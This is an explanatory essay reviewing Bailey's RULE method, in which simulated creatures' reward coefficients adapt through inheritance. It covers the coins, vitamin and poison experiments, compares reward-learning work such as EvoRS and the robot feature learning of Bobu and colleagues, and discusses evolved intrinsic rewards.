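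An Ent that is large enough and has stored enough energy can become ready to breed. If another Ent then touches it, a child appears at once. Any Ent can be a mother or a father. The child inherits body traits from both parents, but reward coefficients only from the mother.

The Ents share a single neural network as their policy, so a newborn starts with everything the population has learned. Bailey trained the network with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The network updates each time the Ents have together supplied 320,000 experiences, which takes 100 Ents about 64 seconds.

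During the initial training, Bailey restarted the world whenever all the Ents died, but in the experiments extinction ended the run, which is stricter than usual. Meinert and colleagues point out that EARL, a benchmark for learning with little outside help, still occasionally returns the agent to its starting conditions. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) cites an earlier finding that several algorithms designed for such settings do significantly worse when resets are unavailable.

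### Seven rewards

Bailey's full reward function has seven components. He found the starting coefficients by trial and error, looking for a population that would persist and collect coins.

| Component | Starting coefficient | Size of one RULE step |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | 0.3 | 0.0095 |
| Having a child (both parents) | 1 | 0.005 |
| Pain, including early death | −1 | never changes |
| Cakes | 0.1 | 0.0038 |
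| Services, such as grooming | 0.1 | 0.0038 |
| Skills, such as playing music | 0.1 | 0.0038 |
| Coins | 0.3 | 0.0114 |

The appendix lists the reward for eating as 0.25 instead of 0.3. An Ent loses 1 point for dying early and 0.3 for being bitten by another Ent. It gets no reward for stored energy itself. The reward for a coin, which is useless, is almost a third of the reward for a child.

### How RULE changes the coefficients

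RULE works on every component except pain, and it acts only when an Ent gives birth.

1. Each Ent inherits a coefficient for each component from its mother, together with an expectation of how much reward from that component it should have accumulated by each age, in bands of 20 seconds.
2. During its life, the Ent keeps a running total of the reward from each component.
3. When it gives birth, RULE compares each total with the expectation for the mother's current age.
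4. If the total is higher, the coefficient and the expectation for that age both rise by a fixed step. If the total is lower, both fall by the same steps.
5. The child inherits the adjusted values.

Suppose a mother gives birth at the age of 90 seconds. She has collected three coins, and her inherited expectation for that age is worth two coins. Her child's coin coefficient will be 0.3114 instead of 0.3. Thirty coins would have had the same effect, because only the direction of the difference counts. The mother's own values change too, so if she is still ahead of expectation when she next gives birth, her second child starts with 0.3228. The coin coefficient takes about 26 net steps down to fall from 0.3 to zero, and about 61 net steps up to reach its maximum of 1.

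To obtain the first expectations, Bailey ran the trained population for 10,000 seconds with fixed coefficients and let the expectations settle.

The expectations have to change along with the coefficients, or a change in a coefficient would lead to further changes in the same direction. When the coin coefficient falls, the same number of coins brings less reward. A daughter who collects as many coins as her mother did could then fall short of an unchanged expectation, and her own child's coefficient would fall again. Bailey found that coefficients always ended up at one of their limits if their steps were too large. He set the expectation step at 1/25 of the expected total, so by a rough calculation the coefficient step must stay below 1/25 of the coefficient, which is 0.012 for coins. His step of 0.0114 is only just below that.

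### Why breeding turns the steps into a vote

RULE does not measure whether coins are good or bad. A mother who wastes half her life on coins passes on a higher coin coefficient. The number of children she has can correct this.

Suppose that, of 20 mothers, ten have collected more coins than expected and ten fewer. The first ten have one child each, and those children inherit one step up. The other ten, who had more time to eat and mate, have two children each, the first inheriting one step down and the second two. The average over all 30 children is two-thirds of a step down, or 0.0076. Ents that starve before breeding don't affect this average. Forty such rounds would take the coin coefficient from 0.3 to about zero.

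Bailey describes the result as effectively a majority vote, which fits because the Ents share one policy. Their observations do not include their own coefficients, so two Ents with different coefficients respond to the same situation with the same probabilities. A child with a low coin coefficient is no less likely to pick up a coin, but the coins it picks up count for less when the shared network is trained on its experience. As such children become more numerous, they supply more of the training data, and the whole population becomes less likely to pick up coins. Differences in how many coins the mothers collect must come mostly from chance and circumstance, such as being born where coins fall.

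A growing supply of coins biases this vote upwards, because the number of coins mothers find exceeds their inherited expectations. The coefficient can therefore fall only if coins reduce breeding enough to outweigh that bias.

### The coins challenge

Bailey first measured how many coins a population could survive. He froze the trained policy, dropped coins at ten constant rates between 0 and 80 per 10 seconds, and ran ten simulations of 10,000 seconds at each rate. Rates up to 30 coins per 10 seconds had no effect on survival. At 50 or more, the population always collapsed, and between 30 and 50 the risk of collapse grew with the rate. The Ents died because they spent too much time on coins and too little on eating and breeding. Each death left more coins for the remaining Ents, which sped up the collapse.

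In the main test, the supply started at 10 coins per 10 seconds and rose steadily. After 10,000 seconds it reached 150 in the faster version and 107 in the slower one. Runs could last up to 20,000 seconds. Bailey combined three factors: continued learning, RULE, and genetic evolution. The table gives the number of surviving populations and, where none survived, the average time of collapse.

| Condition | Faster rise | Slower rise |
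|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0 of 10 (5,020 s) | 0 of 10 (6,192 s) |
| Frozen policy, evolution | 0 of 10 (3,920 s) | 0 of 10 (4,940 s) |
| Learning | 0 of 10 (7,925 s) | 0 of 10 (9,970 s) |
| Learning, evolution | 0 of 10 (5,940 s) | 0 of 10 (8,930 s) |
| Learning, RULE | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Learning, RULE, evolution | 0 of 12 (7,340 s) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

None of the 80 populations without reward updating survived, although all populations survived when the supply stayed at 10. Continued learning helped populations last almost 60 per cent longer than those with a frozen policy, but the learning populations used their improved skills to collect more coins. The supply had reached about 107 to 121 coins per 10 seconds by the average time they collapsed, compared with 70 to 80 for the frozen policy.

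With RULE, most populations survived when the coin supply ended at 204 or 290 coins per 10 seconds. At either speed, a difference this large from learning without RULE would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The average coin coefficient fell to 0.04 in the faster version and 0.03 in the slower one, while the coefficients for eating and breeding barely changed. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer left food or a mate for them, and most lived outside the area where coins fell. Early in the runs, some family lines had coefficients well above 0.3, because mothers who found many coins had daughters who also found many. These lines died out as coins became more harmful. Bailey attributes the few extinctions to chance, which matters more in a small population.

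Adding evolution had opposite effects at the two speeds. In the slower version, the Ents became about half as heavy, lived shorter lives and bred at a much smaller size. Their numbers grew enormously, and towards the end they collected nearly all the coins without the population collapsing, since each Ent had to spend only a little time on them. In the faster version, every population died out before such changes could spread. Bailey suggests that random changes to the body usually help only slightly but can do serious harm in a population already under stress.

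### Vitamins and poisons

Plain coins are harmful only because they take up time. In the third experiment, Bailey kept the trained habit and the coefficient of 0.3 but made each coin affect the Ent directly, as a vitamin or a poison. The stronger vitamin added 10 units of energy, ten times what a newborn gets from its mother, and made an Ent five times as likely to become ready to breed. The weaker one added 0.5 units and raised that probability by a quarter. The stronger poison removed 2 units and cut the probability to a tenth of its usual value, while the weaker one removed 0.5 units and halved it.

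All 12 populations given vitamins survived, six with each strength. The coin coefficient rose to its maximum of 1 after about 4,000 seconds with the stronger vitamin and 8,000 with the weaker one. Survival is weak evidence here, because vitamins should also help a population with fixed coefficients, and Bailey reports no such comparison. The change in the coefficient is more informative, because it rose with vitamins but fell with plain coins in the faster coins challenge, even though the supply grew at the same rate in both. Neither a growing supply nor a general tendency of RULE to lower coefficients can explain both results.

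The Ents came to depend on vitamins and ate much less. Their eating coefficient fell to 0.13 with the stronger vitamin and 0.04 with the weaker one. RULE lowers the coefficient of any behaviour that mothers perform less than expected, even if their descendants may need it again. The experiment never withdrew the vitamins, so it didn't test whether the Ents could return to eating plants.

Poison was much harder to survive. In the slower version, 9 of 12 populations survived and the coin coefficient fell to 0.01. In the faster version, all 12 died out after an average of 4,988 seconds, about as long as populations with a frozen policy had lasted when the coins were harmless.

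Bailey describes a race between harm and adaptation. The harm starts immediately and grows with the supply of poison, while adaptation takes two slow stages. The coefficient must first fall over enough births, and the network must then learn from experience scored with the lower values. Poison slows both stages because it reduces births and leaves fewer Ents to provide experience.

It is unclear whether the speed of the rise alone determined which populations survived. In the published version of Bailey's paper, the results table lists weaker poison with a slower rise for the surviving group, and stronger poison with a faster rise for the extinct group. The appendix captions list weaker poison for both groups, and the discussion attributes the difference to speed. The comparison isolates the effect of speed only if the captions are right. If the table is right, the extinct populations also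 faced a poison that removed four times as much energy, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and strength.

The coin coefficient could have gone as low as −1, and a negative value would have made picking up poison a punishment, but it stopped just above zero, which RULE as written makes likely. With a negative coefficient, a mother who avoids poison accumulates more reward than one who collects it. If this puts her above expectation, RULE raises her child's coefficient back towards zero. Mothers who avoid poison also have the most children, so their steps dominate the vote. RULE can therefore remove a liking for something harmful, but it is poorly suited to creating an aversion. However, Bailey reports that Ents steered around poisons, so something other than a negative coin coefficient must have produced that behaviour.

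### Could learning alone have solved the problem?

Bailey concludes that his results give no evidence that learning with fixed coefficients can solve the coins challenge, because such learning always serves the same reward function. In his 2024 preprint, he stated more firmly that finding a better policy in a single run "appears beyond current learning approaches". In the published version, he says only that a single run adds difficulties, which may be insurmountable. He concedes in both versions that the Ents might have found a better policy over many attempts.

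A fixed reward function with a lower coin coefficient could probably solve the problem easily. RULE reduced the coefficient to about 0.03, and a population trained with that value from the start would have gained little reward from chasing coins. But a designer may not know the right value before conditions change, which is Bailey's broader argument for letting it adapt. The experiment shows only that learning failed with the coefficient fixed at 0.3, not that fixed reward functions fail in general.

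The learner also discounted future rewards steeply. Its discount factor was 0.99 per step, but a step lasted only 0.02 seconds, so a reward 2 seconds away counted for 37 per cent of its value and one 10 seconds away for 0.7 per cent. For an Ent that would starve in 10 seconds, the penalty of 1 for early death counted for less than 0.007, compared with 0.3 for a coin within reach. Bailey argues that collecting fewer coins would have earned more reward under the same function, because the Ents would have lived longer and had more children. That may be true of the reward over a whole life, but PPO was maximising something much closer to the reward over the next few seconds. A run with a longer horizon would show how much this mattered.

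Even a far-sighted learner might not have saved the population. At 50 coins per 10 seconds, 100 Ents sharing the coins equally would each earn about 1.5 points from them in 100 seconds, so a couple of extra children would be worth more. At 100 coins per 10 seconds, with only 20 surviving Ents, each would earn about 15 points, more than an Ent could expect from breeding in that time. Once a population has started to shrink, collecting coins may therefore be the best policy for each individual under the fixed function. This supports Bailey's view that the reward function was at fault. But it also means repeated attempts would help only if the Ents learned restraint before the decline began.

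An accident during development suggests that Ents can learn a lot through repeated attempts. A wrong sign in the formula for the energy used in moving meant that they gained energy by moving backwards. During training, which involved many restarts, they learned to race backwards in tight circles instead of eating, although the reward function does not reward stored energy. In the coins challenge, by contrast, populations without RULE had only about 120 to 160 network updates before they collapsed, compared with roughly 310 over the whole initial training.

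Another possible, though unlikely, explanation for Bailey's result is that the network had lost some of its ability to learn. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), this happened to a standard PPO agent that cycled through four small arcade games. Bailey saw no such deterioration, and the populations with RULE changed their behaviour substantially with the same algorithm. However, he suggests that changing rewards may itself help a network stay adaptable, so the RULE runs cannot entirely rule this explanation out.

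The failure of evolution without RULE is also a limited result. The genes that could evolve controlled traits such as body size, lifespan and stomach size, but not the reward coefficients or the policy, so evolution had no direct way to produce an Ent that ignored coins. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), the agents' neural networks evolved, without rewards or resets. Those populations reached sustainable behaviour, and some agents adjusted what they did to the amount of food and the number of other agents around them. The experiment had no coins challenge, but it shows that a population can learn restraint without a reward function that adapts.

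Bailey compares RULE only with no reward updating, so it is hard to tell which part of RULE matters. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, show how much can depend on the comparison. Their simulated organisms rest, harvest or divide, and pass on part of what they have learned about the value of these actions. With up to 512 inherited updates, all 20 populations filled their grid. When random updates of the same size replaced the learned ones, only two of 20 populations filled it under one method and none under another. But when the random updates were limited to situations the parent had learned about, 18 of 20 succeeded. The remaining advantage of learned updates was mainly speed. They took an average of 2,290 rounds, compared with 7,160 for the limited random updates, counting failures as 20,000.

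A similar test of RULE would keep the size and number of the steps but choose their direction at random. If the vote works as described, most of these populations should die out. An Ent's coefficient does not affect its own behaviour, so a low value acquired at random would not help it have more children, and breeding would not favour low values over high ones. In a second group, the coin coefficient would fall on a fixed schedule regardless of what the mothers experienced. This would show whether survival depends on RULE's use of experience or only on reaching a low value in time.

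## Simulated populations: responding to items never met before

Most populations with RULE survived the coins challenge by giving up a habit, and Bailey's fourth experiment tested whether RULE could also create one. A population that had never met coins or vitamins learned to collect vitamins and went on ignoring plain coins, even as the supply of each grew to 29 times its starting level. The reason is less clear. Under RULE's arithmetic, the outcome depends heavily on starting values that Bailey did not vary, and the agents might have come to collect vitamins through ordinary learning, without any change in the reward function.

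### The experiment

Once the new population could sustain itself in a world without coins, Bailey set the coin coefficient to 0.001 and drew the inherited expectations of coin reward at random between −0.001 and 0.001. Learning and RULE were on, and genetic evolution was off. In one run he dropped plain coins into the world, and in another he dropped vitamins. Each supply rose from 10 to 290 items per 10 seconds by the end of the run at 20,000 seconds. Any item that no Ent picked up vanished after 20 seconds.

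The plain coin is a good control for the vitamin because both runs began from the same trained population, and the two items had the same pick-up action, reward coefficient and supply schedule. If the Ents had been drawn to new objects, or had collected more items because more were available, the effect should have appeared in both runs.

In the coin run, the Ents picked up a few coins by chance, but the coin coefficient and the number of coins collected per Ent stayed at about zero for the whole 20,000 seconds. In the vitamin run, the vitamin coefficient and the number of vitamins collected per Ent began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 seconds. The discovery was slow, as about 1,700 vitamins had already fallen by 1,000 seconds and 4,800 by 2,000 seconds. The coefficient reached its maximum of 1 at about 15,000 seconds, and the collection rate levelled off around then.

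By the end, the Ents in the vitamin run had spread evenly over the area where vitamins fell and were collecting them quickly. In the coin run, they stayed out of the coin area. RULE does not explain why they stayed out, because a coefficient of about zero gives an Ent no reward for keeping away. Perhaps more plants grew elsewhere, or the Ents kept bumping into coins, which counts as pain. Bailey did not look into the cause.

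### Starting with and without a habit

The vitamin runs in the third experiment used the same rising supply, but those Ents began already trained to collect and with a coefficient of 0.3. The faster version of the coins challenge allows the same comparison for plain coins.

| Item | Start | Final coefficient | Time to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger vitamin | habit, 0.3 | 1 | about 4,000 s |
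| Weaker vitamin | habit, 0.3 | 1 | about 8,000 s |
| Vitamin | no habit, 0.001 | 1 | about 15,000 s |
| Plain coin | habit, 0.3 | 0.04 | never |
| Plain coin | no habit, 0.001 | about 0 | never |

The coefficient for each kind of item ends at roughly the same value from either starting point. Bailey concludes that 0.3 was an artificially high value for coins, and that Ents left to discover coins for themselves settle near zero. This description seems right, but the two coin results probably have different causes. When the coefficient started at 0.3, it fell because mothers who collected many coins had fewer children. When it started at 0.001, the Ents collected so few coins that doing so can hardly have reduced their breeding. The dormant run therefore shows that a coefficient near zero can stay there, but not that RULE can identify a new item as useless.

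The missing habit slowed the response to vitamins considerably. With a step of 0.0114, the coefficient needs at least 62 upward steps to rise from 0.3 to 1, and at least 88 to rise from 0.001 to 1. In the third experiment it climbed about one net step every 65 seconds with the stronger vitamin and every 129 seconds with the weaker one. The 26 extra steps would take about 1,700 seconds at the stronger vitamin's rate and 3,400 at the weaker one's. The actual delay was 11,000 seconds compared with the stronger vitamin and 7,000 compared with the weaker one.

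Even after the rise began, each step took about 150 seconds. A likely reason is that the Ents had to learn to collect while the coefficient was still too small to give them much incentive. The comparison is rough because Bailey does not state which strength of vitamin he used in the dormant run, and the two populations were trained separately.

### What the initial expectation does

Ents do not use their inherited expectations when choosing actions, so a high expectation does not make an Ent more likely to try something new. The expectation affects only the coefficients that mothers pass on. Bailey did not work out or test the consequences for a new item, but they follow from the algorithm and the step sizes in his appendix.

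With a coefficient of 0.001, each item a mother picks up adds 0.001 to her running total. No initial expectation is higher than 0.001, so one item is enough to exceed almost all of them. Her child then inherits a coefficient of 0.0124, more than twelve times the original, and the expectation for that age rises by 0.00113.

After that first step, a single item always brings more than the expectation, because the coefficient grows about ten times as fast. If a family line takes only upward steps and every birth happens in the same age band, the expectation is about 0.1 when the coefficient reaches 1, or a tenth of what one vitamin brings.

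A mother who has collected nothing has a total of zero. If her expectation is slightly positive, she falls short of it and her child inherits an expectation of −0.0104. If it is slightly negative, she exceeds it and her child inherits 0.0124. In both cases the expectation crosses zero, so the next mother who gives birth at that age with nothing collected reverses the change. In a family line that never touches a coin, the expectation therefore moves back and forth within a few steps of zero. This alone could have kept the coin coefficient where it was, without the population learning anything about coins.

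Once the expectation is slightly above zero, mothers with at least one item vote for a higher coefficient and all others vote for a lower one. Breeding then decides the result. Suppose that collecting an item multiplies an Ent's number of children by $m$. The upward votes win if the share of Ents that have collected anything is greater than

$$\frac{1}{1+m}$$

The stronger vitamin makes an Ent five times as likely to become ready to breed. If that meant five times as many children, the coefficient would start to rise once 17 per cent of the Ents had picked one up. The threshold would be 44 per cent for the weaker vitamin and slightly over half for a plain coin. With a growing supply, the share of Ents that had picked up a vitamin could pass its threshold while the share that had picked up a coin stayed below its own, which fits both of Bailey's runs.

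The same formula gives 67 per cent for the weaker poison and 91 per cent for the stronger one. RULE should therefore leave the coefficient for an unfamiliar poison near zero if few Ents touch it. But if nearly all of them picked it up by accident and some still bred, their children would inherit a higher coefficient for poison.

Other starting values would have produced very different results. The table shows how a child's coefficient first changes depending on whether its mother collected one item or none.

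| Starting coefficient | Starting expectation | Mother collected one item | Mother collected none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | up | no change |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | down | down |
| 0.001 | −0.05 | up | up |
| −0.001 | 0 | down | no change |
| 0 | 0 | no change | no change |

At a coefficient of 0.001, a mother needs more than 50 items to beat an expectation of 0.05, even though that expectation is small next to the reward of 1 for a child. If 100 Ents shared the starting supply equally, each would collect two items in a full life of 200 seconds. They could each reach 51 only after the supply had risen for about 17,500 seconds, and only if they picked up almost every item.

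Nearly every mother would therefore fall short, and the first child would inherit a coefficient of −0.0104. From then on, each vitamin would count as a penalty, so a mother who collected more of them would fall further below her expectation. If mothers kept collecting, the coefficient would fall to −1 in 88 steps, no matter how nourishing the vitamins were. The extra children that vitamins bring would only add to the downward changes. If the Ents instead learned to avoid vitamins, the expectation for a given age would drop below zero after 45 births. By then the coefficient would be about −0.5, and it would stay near that value.

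An expectation of −0.05 has the opposite effect. Mothers exceed it by doing nothing, so the coefficient climbs towards 0.5 before any Ent has touched the item. It would climb as fast for a poison as for a vitamin, and the Ents would probably start collecting the item long before the coefficient reached 0.5. In RULE, then, a high expectation for a new item creates an aversion to it, while a low expectation creates a liking.

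The choice of starting coefficient also affects what RULE learns. Bailey describes a dormant component as one with a coefficient of zero, but RULE could not respond to contact if the coefficient started at exactly zero, because even a hundred vitamins would add nothing to a mother's total. His value of 0.001 avoids this, but it builds in the assumption that any effect the item has is good. If the coefficient started at −0.001, a mother with a vitamin would do worse than one without, and RULE would push the coefficient down.

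It is uncertain how far this arithmetic applies to the actual runs. Except for the voting formula, it follows single family lines and ignores differences in breeding. It also assumes that the dormant experiment used the listed step sizes, which Bailey calculated for a population that started at 0.3. For the coefficient, this is probably at least roughly true. If he had scaled the step to the new starting value, it would have been at most 0.00004, and the coefficient would have needed at least 25,000 upward steps to reach 1. No family line could fit that many births into 20,000 seconds.

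The expectation step is more doubtful. In Bailey's method it equals 1/25 of the expected reward summed over all age bands, so a step of 0.00113 implies a sum of about 0.028. But 100 Ents that shared 10 coins per 10 seconds, at 0.3 each, would produce a sum of about 3. The listed value would fit if RULE's running totals counted coins in hundredths, the scale on which the Ents observe their own holdings. In that case, a mother might have needed up to 100 items to beat her initial expectation, and after the first few steps the benchmark would settle at about ten items instead of a tenth of one. The directions in the table would stay the same, but far fewer mothers would have voted upwards early in the run.

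### Could ordinary learning have found the vitamins?

The experiment has no run in which vitamins are present but RULE is switched off. This is its largest gap, because vitamins lead to more children, and the Ents were already rewarded for having children. PPO could in principle have learned to collect vitamins for that reason, even if the coin coefficient had stayed at 0.001.

A rough calculation suggests that this is a serious possibility. A gene sets the average number of children in a full life at four, or one every 50 seconds. The learner discounts so steeply that only about the next two seconds matter, so upcoming births are worth about 0.04 at any moment. If a stronger vitamin makes births five times as frequent, they are worth 0.2. The gain of 0.16 is more than half the reward of 0.3 that taught the earlier Ents to collect coins.

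The weaker vitamin would add only about 0.01, which is still ten times the direct reward, but the learner might not detect it among everything else that happens to an Ent. Both figures are optimistic, since they assume that the boost lasts several seconds and that a mate is always within reach. Vitamins also add stored energy, which makes an early death less likely, but most of that benefit probably comes too late for such a short-sighted learner.

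If PPO did find the vitamins in this way, the coefficient would have followed the behaviour instead of causing it. The Ents would have learned to collect, mothers would have exceeded their expectations, and RULE would have raised the coefficient afterwards. The timing does not rule this out, because Bailey reports that the coefficient and the collection rate both began to rise after about 2,000 seconds. The collection rate stopped rising at around the time the coefficient reached its maximum, which fits the view that the coefficient was driving it, but the Ents may have been collecting as fast as they could by then.

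Repeating the run with the coefficient fixed at 0.001 would show what RULE contributed. If collection stayed near zero, RULE was necessary. If collection rose to the same level, RULE only recorded a preference that the Ents had already learned, and if it rose more slowly, RULE amplified that preference. The plain coin cannot replace this comparison, because it differs from a vitamin under both explanations.

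### Poison, chance and what the designer built in

In his 2024 preprint, Bailey set no standard for success in this experiment. He added one in the published version that covers both vitamins and poisons, but he reported no run with a dormant poison, so the experiment meets only the vitamin part of the standard.

With the same settings, the Ents would probably have left poison alone by default, as they did coins. A harder test would scatter the poison so densely that most Ents picked some up before they could learn anything. For the weaker poison, the voting formula puts the danger point at two-thirds of the population, even if no Ent liked the poison beforehand.

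It is also unclear how much the results depend on chance. Bailey describes one run for each of the two items, and his table and appendix of repeated runs cover only the earlier experiments. In the third experiment, all 12 populations with vitamins ended with a coefficient of 1, so the coefficient rises reliably once the Ents have a habit of collecting. It may rise much less reliably from near zero, because a single downward step takes a family line from 0.001 to below zero. RULE then counts every vitamin as a loss, and collecting pushes the coefficient further down.

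Some lines should have started out this way, if the random expectations worked as described. Bailey plots the coefficient of each newborn but mentions only the rise to 1. The negative lines may have recovered while the Ents still rarely found vitamins, or chance may have removed them from a population of about 100. One run cannot show how often the opposite would happen. Bailey also didn't vary the initial expectations, so the experiment doesn't test how much the outcome depends on what the Ents inherited.

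Coins were new to the Ents, but the program already provided for them. The Ents see with 17 rays, each of which returns the distance to an object and its type, taken from a fixed list that already included coins. The network also had an input for the number of coins an Ent was carrying, the pick-up action already worked on fruit, and the reward function had a place for coins. Bailey therefore tested whether a population could find out what a labelled object is worth, without having to work out that a new kind of object existed.

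This design also rules out most generalisation from familiar things. In a standard network, the weights attached to an input that is always zero don't change in training. When the first coin appeared, the network's response to its label must have depended mainly on weights that still had their random starting values. The network could treat a vitamin like fruit only through the distance reading and any general tendency in how it responded to objects. An animal or a network that detects shape and colour would start with more information, which could help or mislead it.

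### Predefined components or a reward function that grows

Bailey treats the experiment as a test of one way to prepare for the unexpected, which is to give the reward function a spare component, here the coin term. RULE can adjust this term like any other, but the designer has to think of it beforehand. The other way is to use a reward function that expands by itself when something surprises the agent enough.

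Bailey notes that the two approaches converge as the designer knows more about possible future rewards, because a designer who could list them all would not need a function that grows. He does not explain how to implement expansion in either version of his paper.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses a robot arm to show what such a mechanism has to do. The robot starts with a few known features, such as the angle of a cup it is carrying, and learns from a person's corrections how much each one matters. If the person keeps pushing the arm away from a laptop and the robot has no feature for distance from laptops, none of its known features explains the correction well. When its confidence in them falls too low, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

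The person teaches the new feature by moving the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance, several times and in different directions. The robot assumes that the feature is strongest at the start of each movement and gets steadily weaker. A neural network learns a function that fits this ordering, and the robot adds the function to its list of features and works out a weight for it. When the robot already had the known features, the resulting reward generalised better than one that a network learned directly from raw positions. The results were less clear when novices taught all the features in simulation.

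A population of Ents would have to do all of this without a teacher. The robot also learns from a correction that something it is ignoring matters to the person, whereas an Ent learns from surprise only that something is unusual. A surprise threshold low enough to catch the first vitamin might also add components for odd collisions and rare arrangements of plants. A high threshold could miss a useful item that looks ordinary.

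The new component also needs a definition. When an Ent picks up its first vitamin, the event worth rewarding could be touching a small object, picking one up, carrying one, or gaining energy suddenly. These happen at almost the same moment, but rewarding different ones leads to different behaviour later. For example, an Ent rewarded for carrying vitamins has a reason to hoard them. Bailey avoided the problem by rewarding changes in an Ent's holdings, which he had defined before training.

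Finally, someone or something has to choose the component's starting coefficient and expectation. RULE's results depend heavily on both, but RULE includes no guidance on choosing them. The speed of change is another difficulty. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that change rewards or related guidance during training, and finds that how the rate of change relates to the learner's stability is still unresolved.

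Some systems now expand their own reward functions, though in a setting with far more outside knowledge. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write and to play characters, using a reward system that began as a single scorer and became a set of linked scoring parts. Every five training steps, an AI designer examined the model's recent answers and their scores, looked for faults such as high scores for bad answers, and proposed several revisions. The system then rescored the same answers under the old version and each revision. It adopted a revision only if it corrected the fault without spoiling sound scores.

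The Ents have no such rehearsal. A bad new component would go straight into the training of the shared network, and the harm would show up as lost members of the population. The designer in EvoRS also starts with a general understanding of good writing, which it can use to guess what a missing component might look like.

Li and colleagues also took the reward system that had developed by the end of training and used it from the start on a fresh copy of the model. On roleplay, this copy scored 60.6, compared with 65.7 for the model whose reward system had grown during training and 60.9 for the model before this training. On writing, the two trained models scored 56.3 and 57.0 respectively, both above the original 54.9. At least for roleplay, using the final reward system from the start did not provide the benefit of developing it during training.

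This is evidence against fixing everything beforehand, but not directly against dormant components. In the predefined version, every part was active from the first step, so parts suited to a well-trained model also shaped the untrained one. A dormant component has no influence until its coefficient rises, so it acts more like a part added later. Li and colleagues did not test the closest match to Bailey's coin term, a version that includes all the final parts from the start at zero weight and raises each weight only when that part is needed.

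## Simulated evolution: inheriting a fear or a liking

A forager that dies at the first bite of a berry learns nothing from it, but its death can still change what later foragers do. Suppose 1 per cent of foragers are born with an aversion to blue berries, and 60 per cent of these live long enough to breed, compared with 50 per cent of the others. If all breeders have the same number of young and the young inherit the aversion, the ratio of averse to indifferent foragers grows by a fifth each generation. Averse foragers become the majority after about 26 generations, even if none of them has ever tasted the berry.

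Foragers could inherit a behaviour, such as turning away from anything blue, or a reward, such as a penalty for seeing blue. An inherited reward helps only if it responds to something the forager perceives before the harm occurs. A forager can learn from a penalty for seeing a poisonous berry, but a penalty for dying of the poison comes too late.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that at least one of an animal's standards for what counts as good has to be innate. If the animal learned every standard, each would require another to guide that learning, and so on without end.

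### Innate goals and learned actions

In an early simulation by Ackley and Littman (1991), agents move around a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Each agent has two small neural networks, as Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. The evaluation network turns what the agent perceives into a number that rates how good its situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. The action network chooses moves, and its weights change with experience. At every step the agent compares its current evaluation with the previous one. If the number has risen, the last move becomes more likely, and if it has fallen, less likely. Children inherit the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network, with mutations, but nothing their parents learned.

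An agent whose evaluation network gives low numbers near predators can learn to keep away from them without being attacked first. Agents without a suitable evaluation network tend to die before they breed, so no designer has to specify that predators are bad.

Ackley and Littman also tracked the genes that affect how agents approach food. Early in a run, the genes for valuing food were similar across the population, while the genes for the starting actions varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Mitchell and Forrest describe this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that individuals once had to learn gradually becomes innate. An innate action works at the first encounter, while an innate value needs some learning first but remains useful if the world changes and calls for a different action.

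Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, closely followed by populations that only learned. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) because the original paper provided no code and few settings. They ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps with each type of agent.

| Type of agent | Average time until all agents died (steps) |
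|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution added only 6 per cent to the survival time of learning agents, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. Longer runs might favour evolution more by giving selection more generations. In these runs, though, the form of the policy mattered more than inheritance. Agents that learned but did not evolve, and chose actions with a short list of soft if-then rules, lasted 1,149 steps.

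As Batali and Grundy point out, Ackley and Littman gave the evaluation network the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these largely determine which agents breed and which die. A forager facing a new berry lacks this advantage. In their own simulations, Batali and Grundy used inputs that were harder to interpret. Some populations still evolved fairly accurate evaluations, but with systematic distortions that often made the agents behave better. An inherited reward can therefore be useful without accurately measuring benefit and harm.

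### Searching for the best reward to inherit

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward function for a learner as the one that gives it the highest expected fitness:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $A$ is an agent with a particular learning method, and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could have. $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, $h$ is the history of one life in that environment with reward function $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life, such as the amount of food eaten. One member of $R_A$ rewards the agent for fitness alone, so the best reward function does at least as well as that one, and it can do better when the agent's life is short or its learning method is limited.

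One of their experiments contains a dormant reward. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the four corners. When food is available, every closed box contains some, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food for the first 10,000.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version gave 0.3 or 0.5 after a meal, −0.01 when the agent was hungry and had just opened a box, and −0.05 the rest of the time. The smaller penalty works as a reward for opening boxes. It led the agent to play with the boxes during the first half of its life, so it already knew where they were and how to open them when food appeared. This agent ate more over its lifetime than one with the best function that rewarded only eating.

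The agent ate nothing before the 10,000th step, but the search that chose its reward function had scored complete lifetimes, including the half with food. The reward function therefore contained information that the agent could not yet have acquired. Singh and colleagues point out that a shaping reward would be less reliable, because its influence could fade before food appeared in the boxes.

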